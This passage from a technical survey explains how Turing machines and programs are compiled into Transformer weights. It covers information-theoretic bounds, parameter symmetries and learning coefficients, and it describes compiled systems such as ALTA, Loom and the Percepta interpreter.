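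These constants can be small. One of Neary and Woods's universal machines has 6 states and 4 symbols. Musat's format adds a fifth symbol to mark the left end of the tape. If the machine never has to move past that end and uses two symbols for input and output, its network has 51 coordinates, 120 detectors and 44 clearing units. The network for balanced parentheses has the same dimensions and differs only in the values of its weights.

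Li and Wang suggest compiling a machine that runs Levin's universal search, which tries all possible programs, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. The prompt then only has to contain the problem, not a program, and the weights stay fixed. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, the search is slower than the best program by a factor that doesn't depend on the input. But that factor roughly doubles with every additional bit in the best program, so the running time can become enormous.

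## How much the weights must store and which weights stay free

The sizes in the previous section belong to particular designs, and another compiler might produce smaller networks. The minimum that any compiler needs depends on whether we measure the size of the weight arrays, the number of bits they store, or the number of directions in which the weights can't move without changing the result. These measures can differ widely. Musat's network for the parentheses machine has 23,928 weights, but the machine's transition table amounts to fewer than 200 bits, and more than a quarter of the weights can take any value without changing the result.

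### Counting transition tables

Each entry of a full transition table names a next state, a symbol and one of two moves, so it has 2|Q||Γ| possible values. With |Q||Γ| entries, there are

(2|Q||Γ|)^(|Q||Γ|)

different tables. Suppose a compiler has to work for all of them, and its networks have to reproduce every step of the machine. Two different tables disagree on at least one entry, so their networks must behave differently there and can't have the same weights. Weights with B bits in total have only 2^B possible settings. Therefore

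B ≥ |Q||Γ| log₂(2|Q||Γ|).

For 6 states and 5 symbols, specifying a transition table takes 30 × log₂ 60, or about 177 bits. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, define the set of tables the same way but also let the tape head stay in place, which raises the figure to about 195 bits.

The bound applies to the set of tables as a whole. A compiler could give a few tables shorter codes, but with ten bits fewer than the bound, it can cover at most one table in 1,024.

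The bound also applies only to the total number of bits, not to their distribution among the weights. A single weight with 177 binary digits could hold the whole table if the rest of the network could decode it. The number of weights has to grow with the table only if each weight has fixed precision.

For a universal machine, the total can be very small. The smallest tables in the earlier list have 24 entries, which take 24 × log₂ 48, or about 134, bits. A simulated table with a million entries still takes about 21 million bits, but they are stored in the prompt instead of the weights.

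### Why the positions carry the logarithm

The bound grows slightly faster than the number of table entries because of the logarithm, but the number of non-zero weights in a compiled table does not. Each detector in the standard design has three output weights, for the next state, the new symbol and the move. All three equal 1 in every table, so only the rows they are in carry information. There are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 ways to choose the rows, so the choice carries log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, exactly what the bound requires for each entry.

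A detector's two input weights and its bias are the same for every table. Together with the three output weights, they make six non-zero numbers per entry, or 180 for the parentheses machine. A machine with 1,000 states and 5 symbols also has six per entry, 30,000 in total, but each entry holds 13.3 bits because the three output weights can be placed in more rows.

The drawback is that many of the weights are zero. The 16,728 feed-forward weights in Musat's network, each −1, 0 or 1, could store about 26,500 bits, roughly 150 times what the table needs.

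### When only the answers have to match

The bound is weaker if the network only has to give the same answers as the machine, because many different tables produce the same answers. The 19 empty entries in the parentheses machine's table can be filled in 60¹⁹ ways, or about 6 × 10³³. All the resulting tables produce the same answers on properly marked tapes, which removes 112 of the 177 bits.

Three of the remaining eleven rules lead to the halting states True or False. Since the machine then stops, the symbol these rules write and the direction they move in don't affect the answer, which removes another 10 bits. Swapping the names of the states R, M and V also changes the table without changing the answers.

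A compiler could also replace the machine with a different one, or with a direct method for matching parentheses without a machine. How much the weights must store then depends on the length of the shortest program for the same task (the task's Kolmogorov complexity), not on the table's size.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* builds a training objective on this idea. It uses the standard definition, in which the complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal Turing machine. Choosing another universal machine changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a program for the first machine also runs on the second if an interpreter is placed before it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the shortest program for a typical random string of a million bits is about as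 long as the string itself.

No procedure can compute K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing that no shorter program eventually produces the same output, and some shorter programs may run forever. Limiting the programs' time and memory makes the quantity computable, and the result falls towards K as the limits rise.

### The least weight norm of a function

Musat proved how K(f) determines the smallest weights that a looped Transformer needs to compute f. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step g, up to a fixed maximum size. The weight norm, raised to the power p, is the sum of |θᵢ|^p over all weights θᵢ. For p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay, a standard training technique, keeps small. For every p ≥ 1, the theorem is

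min (Σ |θᵢ|^p) / g^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum covers networks of every size that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Each non-zero weight has size at least g, so it adds at least 1 to the left side. If all weights are −1, 0 or 1, the left side is the number of non-zero weights. So the theorem is essentially about how few non-zero weights a network can have.

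One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has k non-zero weights. Any unit without a non-zero incoming weight does nothing and can go, which leaves at most about k units. The program lists the non-zero weights row by row. Each one takes log₂ k bits for its column, and everything else, including the weights' values and the row lengths, takes a number of bits proportional to the norm. Together with a simulator of fixed size, this is a program for f. When the non-zero weights all have size g, its length is

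k log₂ k + O(k).

No program for f is shorter than K(f), so k must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The same counting argument applies to transition tables. To reproduce every table's steps, k log₂ k must be at least about |Q||Γ| log₂(2|Q||Γ|). So for large tables and fixed precision, k can't be much smaller than |Q||Γ|. The number of non-zero weights in the detectors is within a constant factor of the minimum.

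The other half of the proof turns a program into a network, using the stored-program reader described earlier. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place k ones in the reader's block of b rows and b columns, so their positions can encode k log₂(b²/k) bits. With b = n/(log₂ n)², each 1 encodes nearly log₂ n bits when n is very large. The reader needs only about 11b more weights, and the interpreter needs a fixed number, so neither affects the leading term.

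### How slowly the two sides meet

For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000. Solving k log₂ k = 1,000,000 directly gives 62,700, a quarter more, although the two agree in the limit. The construction uses many more weights than either estimate. By Musat's formula, the block has 2,518 rows and columns and about 375,000 ones. This is more than necessary, because 146,000 ones can be arranged in enough ways in a block of that size to encode the program. But even with 146,000 ones, the reader's 27,700 weights bring the total to more than three times 50,000. With his formula, the number of ones is within a factor of two of n/log₂ n only for programs of more than 10¹³ bits, or over a terabyte.

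The theorem gives no useful number for a single small function, such as checking parentheses, because K is then a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine, and the interpreter takes up more weights than the program.

The theorem also does not account for running time, including the passes spent loading the program, and it applies only to the best possible weights. Musat does not analyse whether training finds these weights, and because K is uncomputable, nobody could in general verify that it had.

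Within these limits, he draws two conclusions about learning. The first is that, with the right strength of weight decay, the weights that minimise the training loss plus the penalty compress the data about as well as the best program does. The right strength depends on the length of that best description, which is unknown, but a good estimate of the length's logarithm is enough. The second is a bound on errors for new data from the same source. With g = 1, a network with 50,000 non-zero weights that fits all its training examples needs more than 780,000 examples before the bound guarantees anything.

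### Changing the weights but not the function

Different weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's output the same on every input. The simplest is to reorder the hidden units along with their weights. The 164 hidden units in Musat's network have 164! orders, or about 3 × 10²⁹³. The choice of order could encode 975 bits of an unrelated message, five times as many as the table contains, without changing the network's moves.

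Hidden units can also be rescaled continuously without changing the function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so dividing its output weights by c restores the original function. For example, the detector for state R reading `)` could have input weights of 2, a bias of −2 and output weights of ½. If a unit starts with two input weights, a bias and three output weights, all of size 1, rescaling changes their sum of squares to 3c² + 3/c², which is smallest at c = 1. Weight decay therefore favors c = 1 among these equivalent networks.

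In attention, only the product of the query and key matrices affects the scores. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_K leaves the scores unchanged because A cancels. With queries of length D, this gives D² free directions for each attention head. The value and output matrices have the same freedom. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) studies grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share their keys and values. If the matrices have full rank, such changes of basis are the only continuous changes to the weights that leave the output the same.

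Rotary position codes remove most of the freedom between queries and keys. They rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position, which puts a rotation between the query and key matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that a general A then no longer cancels. Only matrices that commute with the rotations still cancel, and these can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts D free directions per attention head instead of D², or D per group of heads if each group shares keys. For 32 heads in 8 groups with D = 128, that leaves 1,024 of 524,288 directions.

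### Unused rows and safety margins

Compiled networks usually don't have full rank, which leaves additional weights free. For the parentheses machine, Musat's attention heads have queries and keys of length 11 but use only one coordinate. In the other ten, the query is zero, so the key can be anything. Likewise, 103 of the 120 detectors have no output weights that matter, and if those output weights are zero, the detectors' input weights have no effect.

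Margins give the weights a third kind of freedom. Hard attention returns the same vector as long as the same position has the highest score. In this network the highest score is always 1 higher than any other, so small changes to the queries, keys and position biases have no effect. The table shows how much each part can change if the weights may be any real numbers.

| Weights for the parentheses machine | Number | Possible changes |
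|---|---|---|
| into the 103 detectors without effect | 5,253 | any value |
| out of those detectors | 5,253 | none, must stay zero |
| keys whose query coordinate is zero | 1,530 | any value |
| other queries and keys, position biases | 1,845 | small shifts |
| value and output matrices in attention | 3,366 | at least 363 directions |
| into and out of the other 61 hidden units | 6,222 | at least 61 directions |

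The remaining 459 weights belong to the embedding and the output. In total, 6,783 weights, or 28% of the network, can take any value, and weight decay would set them all to zero.

The rounding layers of Wei and colleagues give the other weights margins too. A wider margin gives a weight more room to move and reduces the number of bits it must store. Suppose a weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network works as long as the weight differs from its intended value by at most 1/3. The acceptable interval is a third of the range, so specifying the weight takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, the same as choosing among −1, 0 and 1.

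Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how many of their weights are free. Zhao and colleagues describe a single unit, ReLU(ax + b), that always outputs zero. When a = 0 and b = −1, both a and b can shift slightly without changing the output for inputs of limited size. When a = b = 0, some small shifts make the output positive.

### Short programs and the space around them

If a short program leaves more weights free than a long one, it should also occupy more of the space of possible weights. Researchers have proved a version of this for a universal machine with noisy programs. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) replaces every item in a transition table with a probability distribution, from which the universal machine draws a symbol, state or move each time it consults the table. Ordinary tables, in which every probability is 0 or 1, are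 then points in a continuous space of noisy tables.

The volume of this space in which the error stays below e shrinks roughly as e^λ. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a small λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. If all d parameters mattered independently, λ would be d/2. Clift and colleagues prove that

λ ≤ ½ (|Q| + |Γ|) c,

where |Q| and |Γ| are the numbers of states and symbols available and c is the smallest machine size that solves the task. If there is room for 10 states and 8 symbols, the space has 1,440 dimensions and d/2 is 720. The parentheses machine has size 30, so λ is at most 9 × 30 = 270. The machine never consults the entries for unused states and symbols, which can therefore contain anything.

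They also estimated λ for a small task, deciding whether a string contains an A. The space has 30 dimensions, so λ would be 15 if every parameter mattered independently. Their estimates, which they call rough, ranged from 3.2 to 8.1.

The value of λ depends on more than the program's length. Murfet and Troiani show that two machines with the same behaviour can have different geometries around them. An error in one table entry may have the same effect as an error in another, or no effect if the machine corrects it. Error correction can lower λ even though it takes extra rules, so a longer program may have more space around it than a shorter one.

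### From programs to network weights

The 2025 post *From SLT to AIT* asks whether something similar holds for neural networks. The title refers to singular learning theory, which studies learning coefficients, and algorithmic information theory, which studies Kolmogorov complexity. The post starts with a universal machine that receives random strings of N bits. If a program needs C bits, the rest of the string can be anything, so 2^(N−C) strings run that program. With N = 100, 2⁸⁰ strings run a given 20-bit program and 2⁷⁰ run a given 30-bit program, about a thousand times fewer. Choosing strings uniformly at random therefore favours short programs.

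For networks, the post replaces the number of strings with volume. Take all weights within some bounded region as equally likely, and choose a set of weights that predicts the data well. Let C be the logarithm of the region's volume divided by the volume of weights that give nearly the same predictions on every input. A learner that updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule then makes a total error, in bits, of at most

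error of the chosen predictor + tolerance for each prediction + C.

The proof covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters and, unlike Musat's error bound, doesn't require new data to resemble the old. But it doesn't show whether functions with short programs have a small C.

One possible way to show this would be to write a universal machine into some of the weights and the program into others, so that a short program would need fewer storage weights and leave the rest free. The post states this as a conjecture, which its author thinks is probably false for arbitrary architectures. An earlier sketch by the same author presented the idea more confidently, but it contained mistakes, so the post replaces it.

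Unused weights in a network aren't completely free to vary. The author tried to silence unneeded storage units with strongly negative biases. The other weights of such a unit can then vary a good deal, but the bias must stay strongly negative, and large input weights could still overcome it. In a toy case, a unit has one input that is 0 or 1, and its weight and bias are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The unit stays silent on both inputs with probability 3/8, so specifying that it is silent takes log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits. A thousand unused units take about 1,400 bits, which reduces the advantage of a short program. The author's attempts for Transformers all ended with a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length.

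The noisy universal machine avoids this problem because it reads only the entries it needs. But a feed-forward layer multiplies every vector by all its weights, so something has to keep the unused weights from affecting the output.

### Randomly drawn weights

Musat reached a negative result when he asked whether random weights favour short programs. He draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow. There are two cases, depending on the expected number of non-zero weights:

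- If it grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value falls to zero.
- If it approaches a finite number μ, almost every network produces no output and never halts.

The second case occurs because output requires some coordinate with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight in the output layer. When a large network has few non-zero weights, two of them rarely share a coordinate this way. If μ of a network's d weights are expected to be non-zero, the probability that it outputs anything or halts is at most about 2μ²/d. With 100 non-zero weights expected among a million, this bound is 2%.

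He also considers choosing functions directly, with a probability that falls exponentially with their least norm. No such distribution exists, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, but the norm grows only as K/log₂ K, so the probabilities fall too slowly to compensate.

This is compatible with the idea that short programs fill more of the weight space. *From SLT to AIT* uses a uniform distribution, which falls under Musat's first case. If a million weights are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, about 667,000 are non-zero, and practically every sample has a large norm. Such a network can still compute a simple function if most of its non-zero weights have no effect, so a low probability of small norms doesn't imply a low probability of simple functions.

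Small norm and large volume can even favour different ways of storing the same program. Storing a million-bit program directly in a 1,000 by 1,000 block fixes a million entries, typically half of them ones. Musat's sparse block has a smaller norm but leaves fewer weights free, because its zeros matter as much as its ones and the program therefore fixes all 6.3 million entries.

The two results are therefore compatible, and neither settles whether random weights favour short programs in a Transformer. The conjecture in *From SLT to AIT* would have to hold for the networks in Musat's first case, but Musat leaves open what functions those networks compute.

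## Compiled networks that run

Several researchers have written software that sets the weights of a compiled network and then runs it. Bates starts from a transition table, while *ALTA* compiles programs written in its own small language. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents the company Percepta's interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code that compilers can produce from C and C++. *Loom* also runs translated C programs, but on a looped network with a fixed amount of memory.

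| System | Where the program is | What grows during a run | How its makers checked it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bates | weights | the log, by one vector per machine step | example runs | a maximum T, set in advance |
| *ALTA* | weights | only the number of passes | comparison with an interpreter | the length of the input |
| Tzamos | context | the log, by up to five tokens per instruction | Sudoku puzzles | exactness of large addresses |
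| *Loom* | context | only the number of passes | 111 tests against an interpreter | 8-bit numbers, 64 memory cells, 928 instructions |

### From a transition table to PyTorch modules

Bates's package takes a transition table, a list of halting states and a maximum T, and returns a network in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Before the run starts, an encoder turns the input tape into one vector per cell. A decoder then appends one vector for each machine step, after passing the latest vector through nine modules. Here is what they do in step 3 of the run on `B()E`, where the machine is in state R and reads `)` in cell 2:

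| Module | Result in step 3 |
|---|---|
| 1. Transition | state M, symbol `*`, move left |
| 2. Adder preparation | old address 0000010, second number 1111111 |
| 3. Adder | new address 0000001 |
| 4. Projection | drops the adder's seven extra coordinates |
| 5. Visit check | an earlier step wrote to cell 1 |
| 6. Binary search | the latest such step is step 2 |
| 7. Log lookup | step 2 wrote `(` |
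| 8. Input lookup | the input has `(` in cell 1 |
| 9. Symbol assembly | takes `(` from the log |

For a left move, the second number in the adder is 1111111, because adding it and dropping the final carry subtracts 1. For a right move, it is 0000001. Modules 5 to 8 use softmax with a factor of 9999, which makes it act like hard attention.

Bates's paper gives example runs but no test suite or timings. The longest example for the Transformer is `B()((()(()))())E`, which the machine accepts after 81 steps. The example's limit of T = 100 allows only slightly harder inputs. On k nested pairs of parentheses, the machine takes 2k² + 4k + 3 steps, which is 99 for six pairs and 129 for seven. Seven binary digits can number only 128 steps, so the user would have to build a new network for seven nested pairs.

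The package also includes the recurrent networks described earlier. Even with 64-bit arithmetic, rounding errors limit the single-layer version to nine reliable removals from the stack, enough for strings of eight parentheses.

### Compilers for small programming languages

Writing a transition table by hand is tedious for larger tasks. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a Transformer. A `select` operation chooses positions, as attention scores do, and an `aggregate` operation averages the values at those positions. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into Transformer weights.

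Tracr's lookup tables can become very large, because a function of several variables gets an entry for every combination of their values. A table that recognises five-letter words would have 26⁵, or almost 12 million, entries, even if the vocabulary contained only 10,000 words. *ALTA* instead creates one hidden unit for each rule the program needs, so 10,000 units would be enough. One of its programs translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

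A short program for parity, which determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, shows how the compiler works. Each position stores a parity bit and a flag called "done". At first the parity bit is the position's own input digit, and only position 0 is done. If a position is not done but its left neighbour is, it adds the neighbour's parity to its own, with 1 + 1 giving 0, and becomes done. On the input 101, the parity bits and flags change as follows:

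| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0, not done | 1, not done |
| After pass 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1, not done |
| After pass 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last parity bit is 0 because the string contains two 1s.

The compiler gives every value of every variable its own coordinate. Each position also stores two addresses, its own and its left neighbour's. One attention head uses the neighbour's address as the query and each position's own address as the key. The score is 100 for the left neighbour and 0 for all other positions, so after softmax the head returns the neighbour's parity almost exactly. Another head copies the neighbour's flag.

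The feed-forward layer has seven hidden units, one per rule. Two change the parity, one sets the flag, and four clear the results of the attention heads. In the second pass, position 2 has parity 1 and is not done, while its neighbour has parity 1 and is done. The hidden unit for this case is a detector with four conditions instead of two. It adds the four matching coordinates and subtracts 3, which gives 1. Its output weights then add 1 to the coordinate for parity 0 and subtract 1 from the coordinate for parity 1.

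*ALTA* writes these weights once, and the network applies them repeatedly until every position is done. Without such a loop, running a Turing machine for a million steps would take a million copies of the same layers. The machine's halting state can serve as the signal to stop. Other researchers have used generation steps to add loops to RASP programs.

*ALTA* includes an interpreter that runs programs without a network, so a programmer can find some mistakes before compiling. For example, if an attention head selects two positions that hold different symbols, the average of their one-hot codes is not a valid symbol. The interpreter then marks the result as undefined and reports an error if the program uses it.

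The compiled networks gave the same answers as the interpreter in the reported tests. An addition network with 884 hidden units and six attention heads correctly added every sampled pair of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, taking N + 2 passes for N-digit numbers. The network for translating commands was also correct on its whole dataset, with up to 512 passes for the longest examples. It keeps its stack and other working data in extra input positions. The passes don't add positions, so a compiled Turing machine would also need enough blank cells at the start.

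### An interpreter with two-dimensional attention

The Percepta network runs programs that the user supplies in the prompt. To add 3 and 5, for instance, a WebAssembly program pushes each number onto a stack, adds them and outputs the result. After each of the first three instructions, the network appends the resulting number as four bytes, followed by a token that records the change in the stack's height. The change is +1 for each push and −1 for the addition, which replaces two numbers with one. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

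This is a log like those in the earlier constructions. The network adds up the recorded changes to find the stack's current height and the next instruction, then looks up the values it needs by address. Every number has four bytes, so the network handles 32-bit values.

Tzamos gives the network seven layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads per layer, so each head's queries and keys have only two coordinates. Each layer also has 36 gated hidden units. The network has 63,504 weights in total, not counting the embedding and output matrices.

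The gated units here multiply one weighted sum by the ReLU of another, so they can turn an average back into a sum by multiplying it by the number of entries. Unlike plain ReLU units, they can also compute the square of any address, as j × ReLU(j). The lookup by address introduced at the beginning needs these squares because it uses the query (i, 1) and the key (2j, −j²), which give the score 2ij − j². The post prints the second coordinate of the key as j², but without the minus sign the largest address would always get the highest score.

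Two coordinates make the lookup fast because each key is then a point in a plane. The query is a direction, and the highest-scoring key is the point farthest in that direction. That point is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Around the hull, the scores rise to a peak and then fall, so a search can find the highest score without computing them all.

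For example, these are the scores for eight addresses when the network looks for address 5:

| Address | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |

The search first compares addresses 3 and 4. The score rises, so the peak is in the right half. Next it compares 5 and 6. The score falls, so only 4 and 5 remain. A third comparison finds 5. With a million addresses, the search takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. In a run of a million tokens, an attention head would make about 2 × 10⁷ comparisons instead of 5 × 10¹¹, not counting the work of adding new points to the hull.

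All keys of this form lie on a parabola, so every address is a corner of the hull and none can be discarded. The speedup comes from the order of the points. Two writes to the same address have the same key, and averaging their values would give a wrong result. The lookup must therefore prefer the newer write, for example by using Merrill and Sabharwal's small penalty or a hull that stores only the latest value at each point.

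The faster search changes how the software computes attention but leaves the weights unchanged. It computes hard attention. To approximate softmax, Tzamos suggests finding the k highest-scoring keys and applying softmax only to those, which takes O(k + log n) time for n keys.

On an ordinary processor, the network generates more than 30,000 tokens per second, or at least 6,000 instructions per second. Tzamos reports that it solved every puzzle in a set of Sudoku benchmarks and took less than three minutes on a famously hard one. The network runs a conventional Sudoku solver, so these results depend on executing a long program without mistakes, not on skill at Sudoku. The software also includes an exact evaluator and a separate WebAssembly interpreter for more direct checks, according to *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, a PyPI page about an outside adaptation of the code.

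The lookup time grows very slowly, but the log takes up more memory with every token. The size of the addresses is also limited, because their squares soon become too large to store exactly. 32-bit floating point stores every integer exactly only up to 2²⁴, which is the square of 4,096, so addresses above 4,096 are not safe. In 64-bit floating point, the limit is about 95 million.

### A fixed-size computer for C programs

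*Loom* keeps its program, memory and program counter in a context of 1,024 positions, each with a vector of 155 coordinates. Of these positions, 32 are scratch space, 64 hold data and 928 hold instructions. A pass through eight layers executes one instruction and overwrites the vectors. The weights are the same for every program, and each pass takes the same amount of computation however long the run has lasted.

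The design extends the SUBLEQ network of Giannou and colleagues from one instruction to 22. It doesn't need a separate circuit for each, because the second layer turns every instruction into a subtraction. Let b and c be the two numbers the instruction refers to:

| Instruction | Subtract this | From this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | c | b | b − c |
| add | −c | b | b + c |
| increase by 1 | −1 | b | b + 1 |
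| copy | 0 | c | c |
| bitwise AND | 0 | b AND c | b AND c |

The fourth layer then does the subtraction for all 22 instructions. Giannou and colleagues used three layers for this, but *Loom* computes every digit of the result in one. For a digit with place value P, the network takes only that digit and the lower digits of both numbers and computes their difference, D. The result's digit is 1 if D is between P and 2P − 1 or between −P and −1, and 0 otherwise.

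To subtract 3 from 5, or 0011 from 0101, the network computes:

| Place value P | Part of 5 | Part of 3 | D | Digit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 01 = 1 | 11 = 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 = 5 | 011 = 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0101 = 5 | 0011 = 3 | 2 | 0 |

The result is 0010, or 2. Each comparison takes two ReLU units, because ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 for integers t ≥ 0 and 0 for negative integers. Each digit takes three comparisons, so 8-bit numbers need 48 units. The values being subtracted grow with the largest place value, so the subtraction would no longer be exact in 32-bit floating point for words much longer than 20 bits.

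The network uses softmax with scores multiplied by 10, a far smaller factor than Bates's. This is enough because addresses consist of −1s and 1s, so the right address scores at least 2 higher than any other before the multiplication. A wrong position then gets at most e^(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, of the weight of the right one. The last layer of each pass corrects errors of up to 0.1 by rounding stored values back to −1 or 1.

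Two of the instructions, LOAD and STORE, read and write at an address that the program has computed, which the SUBLEQ network can't do. Before *Loom* had STORE, writing to one of the 81 cells of a Sudoku grid took about 400 instructions instead of 4. With STORE, the Sudoku solver shrank from 1,085 instructions to 284 and fitted into a network with half the default number of positions.

The network passed all 111 tests: 42 of individual instructions, 19 of cases such as swapping two values, and 50 of complete C programs, which run for up to 1,000 steps. Its results matched those of an interpreter that executes the instructions directly. The author also checked the subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

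A step takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. One update of the game Snake needs about 84 steps, or 0.84 seconds, and one update of a simple 3D game needs about 500, or 5 seconds. The interactive demos can therefore use the interpreter instead. A version for a programmable chip takes 0.3 seconds per step. The only reported hardware test ran an instruction that raised a stored value from 5 to 6.

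Numbers have only 8 bits, so a pointer can address at most 256 memory cells. Larger networks have up to 224 cells and 1,792 instructions, but they need longer addresses and new weights. The instruction that searches memory for a value requires that value to occur exactly once. If it occurs twice, attention averages the two addresses, and the result may point to an unrelated cell.

### Processors inside pretrained models

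Other projects add compiled layers to an existing language model. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind, Qwenputer and QwenPU. Qwenputer adds a processor based on RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, to the model Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU extends it to handle many numbers at once. QwenPU can run a C program that contains another language model, a small story generator with 260,000 parameters, but it takes about 25,000 generation steps to produce one character of text.

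Chawla and Dhiman avoid the processor by compiling a trained story generator directly into 40 layers added to a smaller Qwen model. Their network produces one character per generation step, and in the tested runs its output matched that of a separate whole-number version. The comparison with the processor approach isn't exact, because the two story generators differ. The directly compiled one predicts text less well, needing 1.145 bits per character on new stories compared with 0.894 for the other. Still, the factor of 25,000 gives an idea of how much work an interpreter can add when it carries out a neural network's arithmetic one instruction at a time.

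The existing model also determines the number format. Qwen uses bfloat16, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore limited the sums in their story generator during training so that each hidden layer would fit in one compiled layer.

The number format also affected Sah's arithmetic circuits, which have a fixed depth and run no loops. With bfloat16, IBM's Granite model solved 99.17% of the six-digit problems in a test of 1,200, and Qwen solved all of them. Using 32-bit numbers for the added circuits raised Granite's score to 100%.

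### What tests and proofs can establish

Sah's results show how running a network can answer a question that a proof leaves open. The sums that determine when to carry a digit can reach 81. Sah proves that with 32-bit numbers, the rounding error is always too small to change a carry. With bfloat16, the proof no longer rules out a wrong carry once the sums exceed 28, but Qwen still answered every test question correctly.

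Running a network also exposes mistakes in its description. For example, Li and Wang's one-layer construction adds vectors of different lengths, which would cause an error in PyTorch. *Loom* needed an additional rounding stage because reading operands with three attention heads caused larger errors than in the one-instruction design. Asymptotic bounds also leave out details that affect speed. A bound of O(1) layers per instruction holds whether an instruction takes a microsecond or the 0.3 seconds that *Loom* takes on its chip.

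Tests, however, cover only the cases tried. *Loom*'s 64 memory cells alone have 2⁵¹² possible contents, and comparing the network with an interpreter can't reveal a mistake that both share. Solving Sudoku puzzles therefore can't establish Tzamos's claim that the network correctly executes any correct program. That claim has to be justified by how the weights were constructed. A proof can show that one step is correct for every valid configuration. By induction, every longer run is also correct, as long as it stays within the limits on precision and memory.

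For some parts of a network, exhaustive testing is as good as a proof. The transition module for the parentheses machine has only 30 pairs of state and symbol to check, and *Loom*'s subtraction layer has 65,536 pairs of numbers. A log lookup can't be tested exhaustively because its input is the whole history of the run, and even a hundred steps allow far too many possible histories. Showing that the lookup always finds the latest write therefore requires an argument about the scores.

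## Whether trained or prompted models behave like compiled machines

A compiled network proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Training, which adjusts random initial weights to fit examples, may produce an algorithm that works on every input within the network's memory and precision, or an approximation that works only on inputs similar to the examples. A language model given a Turing machine's rules in its prompt may follow them without having stored that machine in its weights. High accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't distinguish these cases, so experiments with longer tapes, longer runs or new programs are more informative.

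### How many examples training needs

Wei and colleagues built their binary log to prove a learning theorem for Turing machines that accept or reject every input within T steps. Suppose we draw inputs at random, label each by whether the machine accepts it, and choose the weights that minimise a certain training loss. With 99% probability, the resulting Transformer is wrong on at most a fraction e of new inputs from the same distribution. The number of examples needed grows polynomially in |Q|, |Γ| and log T, and roughly as 1/e². Halving e therefore takes about four times as many examples, and doubling T adds only 1 to log₂ T.

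The loss uses the all-layer margin, which measures how far the weights are from giving a wrong answer. For weights θ and an input x that the network classifies correctly,

margin(θ, x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which the weights θ + Δ misclassify x.

Here Δ can change the weights in all layers at once, and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, falls as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin γ. Suppose some network with p weights reaches this margin on nearly all inputs, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most α. Then about

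α² log p / (γ²e²)

examples are enough, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Extra width costs little because p appears only inside a logarithm, but halving the margin quadruples the number of examples.

This is why the construction includes rounding layers. In the chain of d multiplications described earlier, lowering every weight by 3/d flips the answer, so the margin is at most √d × 3/d = 3/√d, which is 0.017 for 30,000 layers. With rounding, the margin is at least 1/3 for a chain of any length. For the earlier construction by Pérez and colleagues, existing bounds on the number of examples would grow at least in proportion to the number of steps, T. When T is a million, log₂ T is only about 20.

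The theorem assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this loss is computationally intractable to optimise, and that researchers lack a rigorous theory of optimisation even for two-layer networks. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution, so it doesn't extend from short tapes to long ones. The learned network also doesn't have to resemble the compiled one. The compiled weights only prove that a low loss is possible, and the guarantee applies to any weights with an equally low loss, whatever algorithm they use.

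### A loss that favours short programs

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proposes a loss that should be lower for an algorithm than for a table of memorised answers. It adds two lengths in bits: a description of the network, and a description of the training answers for someone who already has the network's predictions. A network that memorises every answer has a long description, while a short program that accounts for the answers keeps the total small.

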